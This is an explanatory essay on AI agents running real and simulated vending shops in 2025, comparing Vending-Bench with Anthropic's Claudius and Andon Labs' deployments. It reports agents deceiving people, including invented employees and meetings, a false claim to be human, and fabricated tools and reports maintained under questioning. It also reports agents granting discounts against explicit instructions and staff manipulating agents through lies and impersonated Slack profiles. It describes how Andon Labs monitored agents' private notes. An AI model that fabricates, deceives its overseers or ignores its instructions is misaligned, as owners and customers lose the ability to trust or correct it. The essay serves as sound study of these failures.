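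Claudius also gave Anthropic employees a standing discount of 25 per cent. Suppose it bought a snack for $2.00 and priced it at $3.00. The discount would cut the price to $2.25 and the profit from $1.00 to 25 cents. A shop can afford this if few of its customers qualify, but one employee asked whether the discount made sense when "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees".

Claudius answered that this was an excellent point and that its customer base presented "both opportunities and challenges". After more discussion, it announced that it would simplify its prices and get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

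This relapse is more worrying than the discounts. Claudius had heard the objection, agreed with it and produced a workable plan, so it knew what to do. Either it lost track of the plan or it remembered the plan and gave in to the next customer anyway. Anthropic's account doesn't make clear which happened. An owner would need to know, because better notes would help in the first case but do very little in the second.

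### Where the money went

The shop's net value fell from $1,000 to just under $800 over the month, according to TIME. Inc. magazine's newsletter *that time ai ran a passive income small business* puts the final figure at around $770. Either way, the shop lost between a fifth and a quarter of its value.

Anthropic attributes the steepest drop to the metal cubes, and Lewis-Kraus reports that a sell-off of cubes cut the shop's net worth by 17 per cent in one day in April. If the shop was worth $900 to $1,000 that morning, it lost about $150 to $170, roughly two thirds of the month's loss or more. If all 40 cubes were involved, the average loss was only about $4 a cube, and charging $5 more for each would have prevented it, assuming people still bought them.

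So the final balance mostly reflects one bad line of business. The discounts and the unsold Coke Zero may have been more typical of how Claudius ran the shop, but a few dollars off a snack hardly affects the total. The Irn-Bru order does not appear in the accounts, although its $85 profit would have recovered more than a third of the loss.

Backlund also said that the models budgeted poorly and tended to spend whatever they had. Claudius once tried to buy five items at about $500 each with around $1,600 in its account. When the purchase failed for lack of money, it bought three and was left with about $100. The $1,600 balance is well above the shop's starting value, so the purchase probably came after the first month.

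### 31 March and 1 April

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs. Nobody called Sarah worked there. When a real employee said so, Claudius's replies turned hostile, and it threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services".

The quarrel had other causes too. Lewis-Kraus writes that several customers had complained about orders that never came, and that Claudius blamed an Andon Labs employee, whom it reported to the company's management for "unprofessional language and tone". Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that he had been sending it very short messages while it wrote formal business letters. He was using Slack, where a few words are a normal reply. Claudius had been told that it was using email, where the same reply can look rude. (Its own instructions, of course, asked it to be concise.)

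Claudius then wrote that it had phoned Andon Labs' main office to complain. Backlund replied that it must have hallucinated the call, since there was no main office. Claudius also claimed that night to have visited the company in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace to sign their original contract. That address is the family's home in the cartoon series *The Simpsons*.

By the next morning, Claudius was also presenting itself as human to customers. Petersson thinks the claim carried over from its argument with Backlund, which was happening at the same time. Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders itself. In a message quoted by TIME, it said it was at the vending machine, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie, and would stay until 10:30. Petersson remembers a shirt instead of a blazer and a time of 11:30, but the written message is better evidence.

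According to Petersson, when employees objected, Claudius insisted that it was a real person and became more combative. It then grew alarmed by the confusion over its identity and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its email tool could not reach the outside world, so the emails probably never arrived.

One employee, uncomfortable with all this, asked whether it was an April Fool's joke. Neither company had planned one, but Claudius adopted the idea. It recorded in its notes a long, imaginary meeting in which Anthropic's security team told it that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the baffled staff, apologised to its customers and went back to running the shop.

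Petersson said the episode lasted more than 36 hours. Anthropic's dates allow 36 hours at most, from noon on 31 March to midnight at the end of 1 April, so he may have been rounding up. Even a shorter episode would have affected customers for most of a working day.

### What nobody could explain

Anthropic says it does not know what set off the confusion or how Claudius recovered. It concedes that parts of the setup were deceptive (for example, Claudius had been told that Slack messages were emails), but it does not claim that this caused the confusion.

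The worst episode of the month fell on 1 April, and models are trained on many April Fool's jokes. The coincidence is odd enough that nobody can rule out the date as an explanation. But Claudius invented the conversation with Sarah the afternoon before, and on Petersson's account it mentioned the joke only after an employee had suggested it.

Backlund saw a more general pattern in which Claudius made things up and then looked for ways to justify them. On another occasion, it mentioned a friend it had met at an international snack conference. When staff suggested inviting the friend to speak at the office, Claudius replied that they had only chatted briefly and it wouldn't feel comfortable asking.

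This pattern fits how the story grew on 31 March quite well. Claudius backed up a complaint about service by claiming a phone call, and when Backlund denied the call, it strengthened the complaint by claiming a visit in person. The visit implied that Claudius had a body, so it could also claim to deliver a parcel in a blazer. The instructions may have made the role easier to adopt, because they called Claudius the owner of a business with a home office, even though they also said it was digital.

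The same pattern might explain the recovery. The April Fool's story was the first explanation that accounted for both Claudius's claims and the customers' objections, so Claudius no longer had to defend those claims. Petersson similarly suggested that the notes of the invented meeting may have been the right text to cancel out the effect of what came before, though he added that he was no expert on this. No one has tested the idea. If it is right, Claudius returned to normal because of a convenient false belief, and an owner could not rely on such a recovery.

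Anthropic avoided basing a forecast on one episode, but argued that it showed how unpredictable models can be over long stretches of work, and that such behaviour could distress customers and colleagues. The company was also concerned about how quickly Claudius had turned against Andon Labs, since its researchers had recently found that models could be self-righteous in ways that might endanger legitimate businesses. If many businesses used agents built on similar models, those agents might all fail for similar reasons.

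### Anthropic's diagnosis

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but it saw clear ways to improve on most of the failures. It thought many of them very likely came from gaps in the scaffold, chiefly in the instructions and business tools. It wanted better search and a customer relationship management system, which is software that tracks each customer's orders and what the shop has promised them. It also named learning and memory as substantial problems.

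Anthropic speculated that Claude gave the discounts because its training as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests immediately. The company suggested that stronger instructions and regular, structured reflection on how the business was doing might help in the short term. Later, developers might train a model specifically for business, rewarding it for sound decisions but not for selling heavy metals at a loss.

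Eagerness to please convincingly explains the discounts and giveaways, and part of the trouble with the cubes. It doesn't explain the Irn-Bru, because an agent that wanted only to please its customer would have ordered the drink. It also doesn't explain why Claudius ignored the customer who warned it about the Coke Zero. In both cases Claudius had useful information but didn't act on it, which looks more like poor follow-through. A tool that turned each request into a task with a deadline might have helped in these cases, while an instruction to be tougher on customers might have made things worse.

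Anthropic's optimism therefore rested on plausible fixes that it had not yet tested separately. It had run one shop for one month with one model, and had no second shop with better tools for comparison. By the time Anthropic published, Andon Labs had already begun to improve the shop's tools, and Anthropic wrote that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon". It argued that for companies to adopt an AI, the AI would only have to be as good as a person at a lower cost in some cases. That standard is reasonable for pricing and stock control, but it is harder to apply to an AI that works competently for most of a month and then spends a day falsely claiming to be standing by the fridge in a tie.

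## What the simulation foretold of the first month, what it missed and why

The Vending-Bench paper gave some warning of Claudius's breakdown on 31 March and 1 April 2025, but almost none of how Claudius would lose money. The table compares the failures by kind, cause, frequency or cost, and remedy.

| In the simulation | In the shop | Same kind? | Same cause? | Similar frequency or cost? | Same remedy? |
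|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes goods have arrived; writes to imaginary executives | Cites a talk with an invented employee; invents a payment account | Partly | No | Unclear | Partly |
| Reports a $2 fee to the FBI | Emails Anthropic's security team | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Threatens a supplier with ruin | Threatens to replace Andon Labs | Yes | Partly | Much milder in the shop | Partly |
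| Tells a story about itself and recovers | Invents a meeting and recovers | Yes | Unknown | Unclear | None |
| Writes notes and never rereads them | Drops discounts, then brings them back | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Sets prices too low | Sells metal cubes below cost | Partly | No | Much costlier in the shop | Partly |
| Nothing | Gives discounts and gifts to people who ask | No | No | No | No |
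| Nothing | Ignores a $100 offer for a $15 drink | No | No | No | No |
| Abandons the business | Nothing: Claudius kept trading | Possible false alarm | – | – | – |
| Restocks before the goods arrive | Nothing on record | Possible false alarm | – | – | – |

Every clear match comes from the same day and a half in the shop. The failures that cost money have weak matches or none.

### A breakdown with precedents

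The closest match is the letter to the authorities. In both cases, a Claude model that had lost track of its situation wrote in alarm to people who deal with crime or security. Few people in early 2025 would have expected that of an AI shopkeeper, so the simulation deserves some credit. But the simulated agent wrote because it thought somebody was stealing $2 a day from a business it had already closed. Claudius wrote after customers pointed out that it had no body, and it was alarmed about its own identity.

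When the host of The Cognitive Revolution asked where a human check would be most useful, Backlund picked outgoing email. A person reading it would have caught the report to the FBI and the threats to the supplier in the simulation, and the emails to Anthropic's security staff in the real shop, but would have missed most of the discounts, because Claudius gave those out on Slack.

Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened its supplier every day for months, while Claudius threatened Andon Labs for about a night. Both threats rested on a false claim about the partner: Haiku thought its goods had never arrived, and Claudius cited a conversation with an employee who didn't exist. Claudius became more hostile when an Andon Labs employee corrected it, although a manager might have concluded from the simulation that correcting such an agent would be enough.

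Backlund and Petersson also noted that different companies' models reacted differently to trouble. A careful reader could have expected a Claude model in difficulty to send more and angrier messages, as Claudius did, while another company's model might go quiet. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that all of Anthropic's models had been very emotional in the simulation, and Backlund said that Claude and xAI's Grok differed in much the same way in real offices. These are only impressions, and the founders formed some of them after the first month. But if Claude models share a temperament, simulating one could give some warning about later ones.

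The recoveries also look alike, since Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claudius both went back to work after writing fiction about themselves. But Gemini's story led it to a true fact, the date on an email, while Claudius's story of a meeting was entirely false. Backlund and Petersson had found that agents rarely recover, so a reader would have expected Claudius not to. Claudius matched a rare exception, which doesn't show an owner how to make an agent recover.

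Claudius broke down in the office even though people answered it, so a meltdown doesn't require silence or being unable to close the business. This counts in the simulation's favour, since its meltdowns might reasonably be blamed on its design, which gave the agent no way to close the business, no replies, and the same reminder over and over.

But the office had its own sources of confusion. Claudius's instructions misled it about Slack, and the standard reminder may have contributed there too, since most of the code was the same. Talking to people also gave Claudius a way out that the simulated agents lacked, because an employee's question about April Fool's Day gave it an excuse.

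Claudius soon went back on its plan to end discounts. It is harder to judge whether the simulation foreshadowed this failure. In the simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never looked up its daily notes. Claudius's failure had a similar cause only if it lost track of its plan, which is unclear from Anthropic's account.

### Customers with no voice

Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that chat was "by far" the biggest difference between the simulation and the shop. In Vending-Bench, only suppliers answered the agent, and the agent was their customer. A model that was too eager to please might have paid a supplier's asking price, but it could not give in to its own customers' requests because it did not chat with them. The human participant tried to bargain with suppliers, but no supplier had instructions to pressure the agent in return.

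Anthropic's staff put plenty of pressure on Claudius. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, said that one of his colleagues got $200 out of Claudius by telling it that it had already committed to a discount. Graham didn't say when this happened. The shop lost only a little over $200 in its first month, mostly on metal cubes, so either the trick came later or profits on other goods covered the loss.

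Such a trick works when a customer lies about the past and the agent never looks up its notes to check what it has promised. Vending-Bench had shown agents neglecting their notes, but this habit was fairly harmless there because no customer could tell them such a lie.

The $100 offer for a six-pack of Irn-Bru was impossible in the simulation for a mathematical reason as well. Suppose the reference price is $15, which is what the drink costs online, and the elasticity is −1.5, as for the invented cola. If the formula was linear, as Petersson recalled, the price factor at $100 would be:

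1 − 1.5 × (85 / 15) = −7.5

Predicted sales would reach zero at $25, and the program turns any negative result into zero. The formula could describe average demand, but not one Scottish customer willing to pay far more for a drink from home. It also ignored the prices of other drinks nearby, so it would have predicted the same sales for a $3 Coke Zero beside a fridge of free ones.

Selling below cost is a less clear case, because simulated agents could set any price, and GPT-4o mini did charge too little. But a simulated agent was unlikely to make the cube mistake. It had to buy goods before it could stock and price them, so it had at least seen the wholesale price. In the office, a customer asked for a cube and Claudius quoted a price before doing any research. Vending-Bench had no special orders like this, where the sale comes before the purchase.

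Better figures on demand would not have exposed these problems. GPT-4o made up the demand figures in Vending-Bench, whereas *AutoVend* used real vending records and checked its simulated demand against observed sales. That should make its simulated profits more believable. But sales records don't include conversations, so the same method would still have missed the customer who talks an agent into a discount.

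Ahmed and Khalil (2026), in *Memphis*, call this kind of gap coverage error, meaning that a simulation may be wrong about situations its designers never observed. They mention Anthropic's shop as an example of basic mistakes in real work by the kind of model that does well on benchmarks. They also derive a limit on how far a simulated score can be from the real one:

difference in expected score ≤ highest possible score × sum of the expected errors at every step

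The error at each step is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the simulation's probabilities for the next event differ from the real ones, weighted by how often the agent reaches that situation in reality. If a customer is almost certain to write and ask for a discount, a simulation whose customers can't write has an error close to 1 at that step. One such step is enough for the limit to allow almost any difference in score, though the true difference may be much smaller because the limit is a worst case. A simulation can therefore predict snack sales very accurately and still give no assurance about a shop that does much of its business by chat.

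More runs can't reduce coverage error; that requires observing more of the world. Ahmed and Khalil did this by starting with a real attempt, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol directed two workers in Cairo to make as many desk lamps as possible on a small budget. The model bought one of the five stands in a shop, failed to find more, and finished two lamps. Ahmed and Khalil then used the transcripts to build a simulation of the first two working days. In the simulation, the model again bought too few stands and gave up looking, and it averaged one lamp. The simulation reproduced both the kind of failure and its cause, but only because it was based on the real failure.

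### Failures that stayed in the simulation

Failed runs in Vending-Bench usually began with an attempt to stock goods that had not arrived. Nothing like this is on record for the shop, probably because Andon Labs acted as the wholesalers and also restocked the fridge. Whoever came to restock would normally know whether the goods were there, whereas the simulated sub-agent could only report an error.

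Claudius never abandoned the shop either. Its customers kept writing, so it always had something to respond to, while a simulated agent that had given up received only the standard reminder. Even during its dispute with Andon Labs, Claudius talked about finding another company to restock the shop, which would make sense only if the shop were staying open.

This may not have been a false alarm, though. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up within a month in one of its five runs, the FBI run, and may have done so in a second, in which it never worked out how to stock the machine. If one shop in five fails that way, a single shop has an 80 per cent chance of getting through the month, and if two in five do, the chance is 60 per cent. The model's simulated sales lasted 102 days on average, more than three times the length of the real shop's first month, so later failures had no time to appear.

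Claude 3.5 Sonnet overstocked in the simulation, whereas Anthropic reports that Claudius monitored its stock successfully in the real shop. However, Claudius's instructions warned against ordering far more than the shop could hold. If the warning prevented overstocking, the simulated failure was useful to know about, but the shop's record doesn't show whether Claudius would have overstocked without it.

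Other ideas for making an agent more reliable would have helped the snack trade most. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that he would have the agent find orders that dependably made a profit, put most of the machine's slots on a fixed routine and keep a few for experiments. The host, Nathan Labenz, preferred to give the agent a short summary of its stock and recent sales instead of a long history. Both ideas address the way simulated agents wandered off their task. Neither would have stopped a customer on Slack from getting 25 per cent off, unless the owner also took away Claudius's freedom to grant it. Backlund agreed that a fixed workflow would help a lot, but he expected the real world to be too messy for that to be enough.

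### A score that pointed the wrong way

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made an average profit of about $1,718 in runs that lasted roughly 124 days, or about $14 a day. At that rate, the office shop would have made more than $400 in a month, but it lost a little over $200.

Claudius lost more than 20 per cent, while the worst of the five Vending-Bench runs finished with $476, a loss of less than 5 per cent. Losing money quickly was hard in Vending-Bench because suppliers were honest and unsold goods counted at their purchase price, so buying stock did not reduce net worth. An agent that did nothing paid $2 a day, or 12 per cent of its starting money over 30 days, which is a smaller percentage loss than Claudius's.

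The paper has no score for Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model that ran the shop, because by Petersson's recollection the paper came out about two days before the model did. A higher score would have made the forecast worse, and a lower one would have been right only by accident, since a simulated agent couldn't lose money on discounts.

The score might still be a reasonable guide to how well a model would run a snack machine without chat, as Petersson believes. The shop's published net value can't be used to test this because it combines snacks and special orders.

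Models learn from human writing, so they probably already know roughly what sells from a vending machine. Petersson also told The Cognitive Revolution that he would like to make the simulated market less predictable by using absurd numbers, such as a $20 Snickers bar that still outsells a $1 Coca-Cola, to see whether agents adapt. The founders hadn't done this by August 2025. By then, Anthropic's staff had already created unusual demand in a real shop by ordering tungsten from a snack fridge.

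### Foresight or hindsight?

The case for foreshadowing depends on four claims:

- Backlund and Petersson described a pattern of failure before the shop opened.
- Claudius then showed the same pattern.
- The likeness is too close to be luck.
- The simulation and the shop shared something that caused it.

The dates are correct, and CBS News also places the FBI incident before the shop opened. But CBS calls the simulated agent Claudius and says that "administrators" told it to continue. The agent was actually an older model, and it was refusing an automatic reminder. Retellings like this make the two episodes look more alike than they were.

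Whether Claudius showed the same pattern depends on how broadly we describe it. Take twelve things it did in its first month. It invented a payment account, sold cubes below cost, granted discounts, gave goods away, ignored the Irn-Bru offer, kept Coke Zero at $3, brought back discounts it had dropped, cited a conversation with the nonexistent Sarah, threatened Andon Labs, claimed to be human, emailed security, and recovered by inventing a meeting. The number with a precedent in the February paper changes with the breadth of the categories:

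| Breadth of category | Example | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Same act and same trigger | Writes to the authorities because a fee keeps leaving its account | 0 of 12 |
| Same act, any trigger | Writes to the authorities in alarm | 4 of 12 |
| Same general fault | Acts on false information | 12 of 12 |

The four matches in the middle row are the threat, the emails to security, the recovery, and Sarah, who resembles the imaginary executives in the FBI run. The broadest categories match all twelve because each involves false information, a bad price, a missed sale or a failure to use what the agent knew. Those categories would also cover most of a careless human shopkeeper's mistakes. The middle row is the fairest test, but someone else might count three or five matches there.

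The paper also describes at least eight specific behaviours that are not on record for the shop. Simulated agents stocked goods too early, closed the business, lost the format for tool requests, gave up, thought their money had gone, looked for a new site, reordered goods they had in storage, and slowed down over the months. Low prices and unread notes are arguable matches. Adding these two and the four clear matches gives 14 behaviours to compare with 12 events, or 168 pairs. If each pair had a 2 per cent chance of looking alike, we would expect three or four matches by luck. The 2 per cent is a guess, but the calculation shows how easily a long list of behaviours can produce a few resemblances.

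Chance matches would tend to be scattered across the month, though, and these occurred close together. In the FBI run, the agent misread a delivery, wrote to imaginary executives, accused somebody of theft and then contacted the authorities. In the office, Claudius cited an imaginary employee, turned on its partner and then contacted security. A similar sequence is better evidence than several unrelated similarities. The threats to the supplier and the recovery through a story came from other models in other runs, so the fairest count is one good match and two loose ones.

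Asking readers of the paper in March 2025 to predict what would go wrong in the shop would have avoided hindsight bias, but nobody published such predictions. The closest substitute is what the founders remember expecting. They knew the simulation as well as anyone, and the special orders still surprised them, which supports calling such orders a blind spot.

The change of model between the simulation and the shop makes it harder to argue that their failures had a shared cause. Petersson told Latent Space that there was no change and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran the first shop, but Anthropic's 2025 account, which is better evidence than his recollection a year later, names Claude Sonnet 3.7. Still, Backlund and Petersson saw models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google misread deliveries in the same way, so it was reasonable to expect something similar from the next Claude, although that failure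 didn't turn up in the shop.

The samples are also too small to tell whether the simulation made breakdowns look too common or too rare. At 95 per cent confidence, one report to the FBI in five runs is consistent with a true rate of about 0.5 to 72 per cent, and one breakdown in one shop is consistent with a rate of 2.5 to 100 per cent.

The shop's customers were unusual, and few other workplaces would have bought 40 metal cubes. This probably affected the size of the losses more than the kind of failure. Claudius gave discounts to people who appealed to fairness, and any customer who can write to the shopkeeper can make that appeal.

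The staging matters more on the supply side, where Andon Labs played the wholesalers. Both the simulation and the shop therefore had honest suppliers, and neither tested how an agent would deal with a dishonest one. Their agreement on this point is not evidence that an agent would cope with one.

### What each test cost

A typical Vending-Bench run used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours. At an assumed $3 per million tokens, a run costs $75, and the five runs for one model cost $375. The founders paid more than they would have with a later design because the first version had no prompt caching, which lowers the price of text a model has already read. Nobody has to supervise a run, and several can run at once.

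The shop needed a month of attention from Andon Labs' staff. If this took an hour each working day at $40 an hour, the labour cost about $840, and the shop lost another $200 or so. The same money would have paid for about 14 more simulated runs.

Those runs would have given a better estimate of how often agents break down, but even a thousand runs, costing $75,000, would have revealed nothing about discounts. A short real trial can fill in some of what a simulation leaves out. Ahmed and Khalil built their simulation from five shifts in Cairo, in which two people worked a total of 38 hours.

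Anthropic says its staff tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could chat with it, so ten colleagues chatting with it for an afternoon would probably have shown that it gave discounts too readily, without the need for a shop. However, its return to discounts took days to appear, and the demand for tungsten cubes started with one person's joke and spread through an office.

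## More machines, better tools and hostile customers, summer to December 2025

By the end of August 2025, AI agents were running seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Andon Labs had tried six language models in the job. More than 500 people had used the machines, and sales had passed $14,000. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help.

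These figures come from Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), which also explains how the company monitored its agents. Staff read almost every Slack exchange with customers, but they couldn't read all of the agents' reasoning, tool use and messages to each other. Andon Labs had other models scan this material in short extracts for obvious misbehaviour. Short extracts often don't show whether an agent is telling the truth, so a reasoning model periodically reviewed longer ones. Andon Labs also gave its agents a place for private notes, told them that nobody else could see the notes, and monitored what they wrote there. The published examples are the ones this system caught and the company chose to share, so they don't show how common each failure was.

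### A crisis over refunds

One deployment had two agents for daily operations and a third as their CEO. Customers were asking for refunds, which Andon Labs' staff handled by hand, and for a while the staff didn't reply. After about half an hour, the CEO agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, was writing in capital letters about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and claiming that the payment system was permanently blocked and the foundation of its empire destroyed. It also filled its records with notes and tasks in the same style, which served almost no purpose.

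The February simulation had produced something very similar. Backlund and Petersson recorded that Claude 3.5 Haiku, the agent that threatened its supplier every day, ended up warning of "total nuclear legal intervention". The shared vocabulary is striking, but it may only show how Claude models write when a situation looks urgent.

The causes only partly overlap. Simulated meltdowns usually began with a false belief about a delivery. The CEO agent was right that customers were waiting for refunds and nobody was answering, but it wrongly concluded that half an hour of silence meant permanent ruin. A tool that corrected agents' mistakes about deliveries would have prevented many of the simulated meltdowns but not this one.

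In both settings, however, an agent needed a reply from somebody, got nothing useful and kept writing. Andon Labs found that grandiose language seemed to grow as models read their own and each other's messages, and that in extreme cases the agents stopped using their tools efficiently. This fits the experiment by Sinha and colleagues in which a record full of mistakes led models to make more.

Agents in real businesses also have to wait for replies, because people take breaks. An owner who had read the FBI trace might have told the agent how long a reply normally takes and what to do in the meantime, which would have helped here. So the simulation foreshadowed the kind of failure and partly its cause, and it suggested a plausible remedy. The crisis seems to have done little harm beyond delaying refunds.

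The agents talked of empire, but when Andon Labs looked for power-seeking, it found no agent that had refused maintenance or a shutdown, or tried to collect sensitive information about customers. The operations agents never went behind the CEO agent's back in months of working together. The agents were just much sillier in their messages to each other than in their messages to customers. When somebody suggested stocking gym membership cards, an operations agent promised a proposal within two hours, and the CEO agent hailed an "empire transformation".

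### Fifty thousand dollars of credit

Another Claude Sonnet 4 agent held a Happy Hour when everything cost $1, including expensive special orders. A customer whom Andon Labs calls Mark wanted nothing in stock and asked to buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1.

A second customer, "Ben", then asked for 1,000 of these credits. The agent misunderstood him in a way that would have saved it, and offered $1,000 of credit for $1,000. Ben told it to do the maths correctly:

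credit: 1,000 × $50 = $50,000

price: 1,000 × $1 = $1,000

The agent agreed, and moments later it let Ben pay the $1,000 out of his new credit. It now owed him $49,000 of goods and had received nothing for them. Its net loss would have been the same if he had paid in cash. Ben spent $13 of the credit on other Happy Hour orders, leaving $48,987. In an alert to Andon Labs about the Happy Hour, the agent listed his $1,000 as a major injection of cash.

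A customer called "Adam" asked whether a Tesla Cybertruck was on the menu. The agent said yes, for $1, and added it to an order with three tungsten cubes for $3 and a $10 bundle. The agent estimated that the Happy Hour orders would cost about $493,345 to fill and bring in $40.

Andon Labs blames both eagerness to please and a poor grasp of what is reasonable. Its agents often gave discounts despite explicit instructions not to. This one may also have been distracted by a customer's request to include a trust score and a business score in every message. It gave Ben ten out of ten on both, and seemed to prioritize the scores over profit.

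The February simulation could not test for this, because an agent had no way to sell credit or a car it didn't own, and no customer could suggest the idea.

Customers also put a stop to it. One of them, "Craig", warned the agent that the Happy Hour wasn't sustainable, and the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled the orders. Andon Labs found that reminding the agent it was supposed to make a profit and asking whether its plan was feasible generally worked, and it didn't matter much whether an employee or a friendly customer did this. Because the simulation left out conversation, it left out both the people who exploited agents and those who rescued them. An ordinary shop can't rely on customers to step in, since most would happily accept the $1 car.

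### A tool and a team that didn't exist

An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 claimed to use an automated script that filled an Amazon basket and stopped just before payment, but it had no such script. When Backlund asked about it, the agent gave a name for the tool, a list of five inputs and a checkout link that expired after 15 minutes. He warned that lying could lead to closer monitoring, a different model or a shutdown. The agent offered to stop using the tool but never admitted that the tool didn't exist.

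Petersson got a similar result from gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. When he asked who made sure that prices were fair, the agent described a pricing and finance team with four roles. When he asked for their names, it noted in its reasoning that it had none and shouldn't fabricate real ones, then made up four. Asked for a safety inspection report that didn't exist, an agent on the same model provided a link and a summary that mentioned a repaired hinge. It also claimed to have emailed him a copy, although it had just reasoned that it couldn't send email.

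Deception is often hard to distinguish from forgetting. An agent may give the wrong status for an order because the right one has dropped out of its context window, and most agents apologised when a customer pointed out such a mistake. The two gpt-oss-20b cases are better evidence of deception than the Amazon script, because the agent's reasoning shows that it had noticed the problem before it answered. In almost all the deception that Andon Labs found, the agent invented something to satisfy the person asking.

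Simulated agents had also invented things, such as the executive team in the FBI run. But nobody in Vending-Bench asked an agent to explain itself, so the simulation couldn't show how agents would add to their inventions when questioned. The first month of the real shop showed this when Claudius made up a visit to support its claim about a phone call that never happened. On this point, the first real shop was a better guide to later ones than the simulation was.

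Some failures came from the scaffold. Agents saw only the display names of Slack users, so some people copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person still had to approve the purchase. Andon Labs concedes that better foresight could easily have prevented this, but argues that nobody can spot every such flaw in advance.

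### Checklists for Claudius

Anthropic's own shop expanded over the same months, adding a second machine in San Francisco and new ones in New York and London. In this second phase, which Anthropic described on 18 December 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic didn't train a model specially for shopkeeping or add new defences against manipulation.

Several changes addressed failures of the first month. Claudius now had software to track customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders, and its stock list always showed what it had paid. It could use a web browser to check prices and delivery times itself. It could set reminders, and it could send payment links so that customers paid before it ordered. It still couldn't pay for anything without going through a person.

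Claudius also began handling conversations in parallel. Backlund told Latent Space that the original agent might have ten Slack conversations open at once and had to jump between them as messages arrived. The new version ran several branches of the same agent, each concentrating on one conversation and sharing some memory with the others, though to customers it still looked like one shopkeeper.

Anthropic thinks that forcing Claudius to follow procedures was among the changes that helped most. In the first month, it would quote a low price and an optimistic delivery date without checking either. Its new instructions made it check both with its research tools before answering. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were more realistic. Anthropic says it had rediscovered the value of bureaucracy, because a checklist records what an organisation has learned from earlier mistakes.

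This remedy came from the experience with the tungsten cubes, not from the simulation, which had no special orders. It worked, perhaps too well at times. In November, CBS News reported a message from an employee asking why they had just spent $15 on 120 grams of Swedish Fish, a chewy sweet.

Anthropic also introduced Clothius, an agent that designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes. This became easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave logos itself. Anthropic attributes part of Clothius's success to a clear division of labour, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

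As the second phase went on, the weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. It is hard to tell which change was responsible, because Anthropic replaced the model, the tools and the instructions without testing each one separately. Meanwhile, its staff grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have improved the shop's results even if Claudius was no better at running it.

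### Seymour Cash

The most ambitious addition was a manager, a CEO agent called Seymour Cash. Petersson told Latent Space that the team created it because Claudius still wasn't putting money first, and that they instructed it as strongly as they could to care about profit. Seymour Cash set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back to it on Slack.

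Seymour Cash took to the style of the job. One message congratulated Claudius on a day's revenue of $408.75, banned any price with a margin under 50 per cent and ended with a call to "build the empire". It also gave a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, of which the shop had earned $2,649.20, and put the remaining gap at $12,287.25. The gap was actually $12,350.80. (Andon Labs anonymised the examples in its August report, so the CEO agent in the refund crisis may have been Seymour Cash too. If it was, the two companies' accounts partly describe the same shop.)

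After the CEO, Seymour Cash, arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash approved about eight in every nine of Claudius's requests to be lenient with a customer, and turned down more than 100.

Refunds matter more than their number suggests, because a discount gives up part of a price and a refund gives up all of it. Suppose every item costs $4 and a discount takes off $1. The counts in this example are invented, but they change by the proportions that Anthropic reports:

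| | Discounts | Cost | Refunds | Cost | Total given away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the CEO | 100 | $100 | 10 | $40 | $140 |
| After the CEO | 20 | $20 | 30 | $120 | $140 |

With these numbers, the shop gives away as much as before. The real balance depends on how many refunds there were initially, and some customers may have been owed a refund. Still, a manager who looked only at the discounts would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

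In November, Logan Graham of Anthropic presented the AI CEO, Seymour Cash, to CBS News as a source of useful insights, and the programme described it as the solution to the staff's scams. But a month later, Anthropic wrote that the business may have started making money in spite of its CEO. It also pointed out that Seymour Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and so had many of the same weaknesses.

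Backlund said the supervision failed because Seymour Cash would first defend the margin, then agree to an exception when Claudius explained that the customer was in a difficult situation. Petersson's guess is that both agents were still helpful assistants despite their instructions. After they had talked to each other for a few hours, their context windows held little except their own messages, and they drifted back towards the helpful behaviour they were trained for.

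Staff sometimes woke up to find that the agents had been exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. In one exchange, the agents celebrated nearly 13 hours of work and revenue of "$527+infinite pipeline". Anthropic eventually dealt with this by giving the agents firmer instructions.

This failure had a precedent in testing, but not in Vending-Bench, where the sub-agent in the February simulation was only there for practical jobs. When Anthropic released the Claude 4 models, it published a risk assessment that included conversations between two copies of Claude. The science magazine Nautilus quotes its finding that in 90 to 100 per cent of these conversations, the two copies quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They went on to thank each other profusely and then became spiritual. This experiment was far cheaper than running a business,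 and it had shown what could happen when two Claudes were left alone together.

### Onions, a security guard and an election

A better shopkeeper could still agree to odd deals. A product engineer at Anthropic asked whether Claudius would agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour Cash responded enthusiastically and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January, and the two sides would settle the difference between the market price and the agreed price. The shop would pay the engineer $60 (400 × $0.15) if onions rose to $0.80 a pound, and receive $60 if they fell to $0.50.

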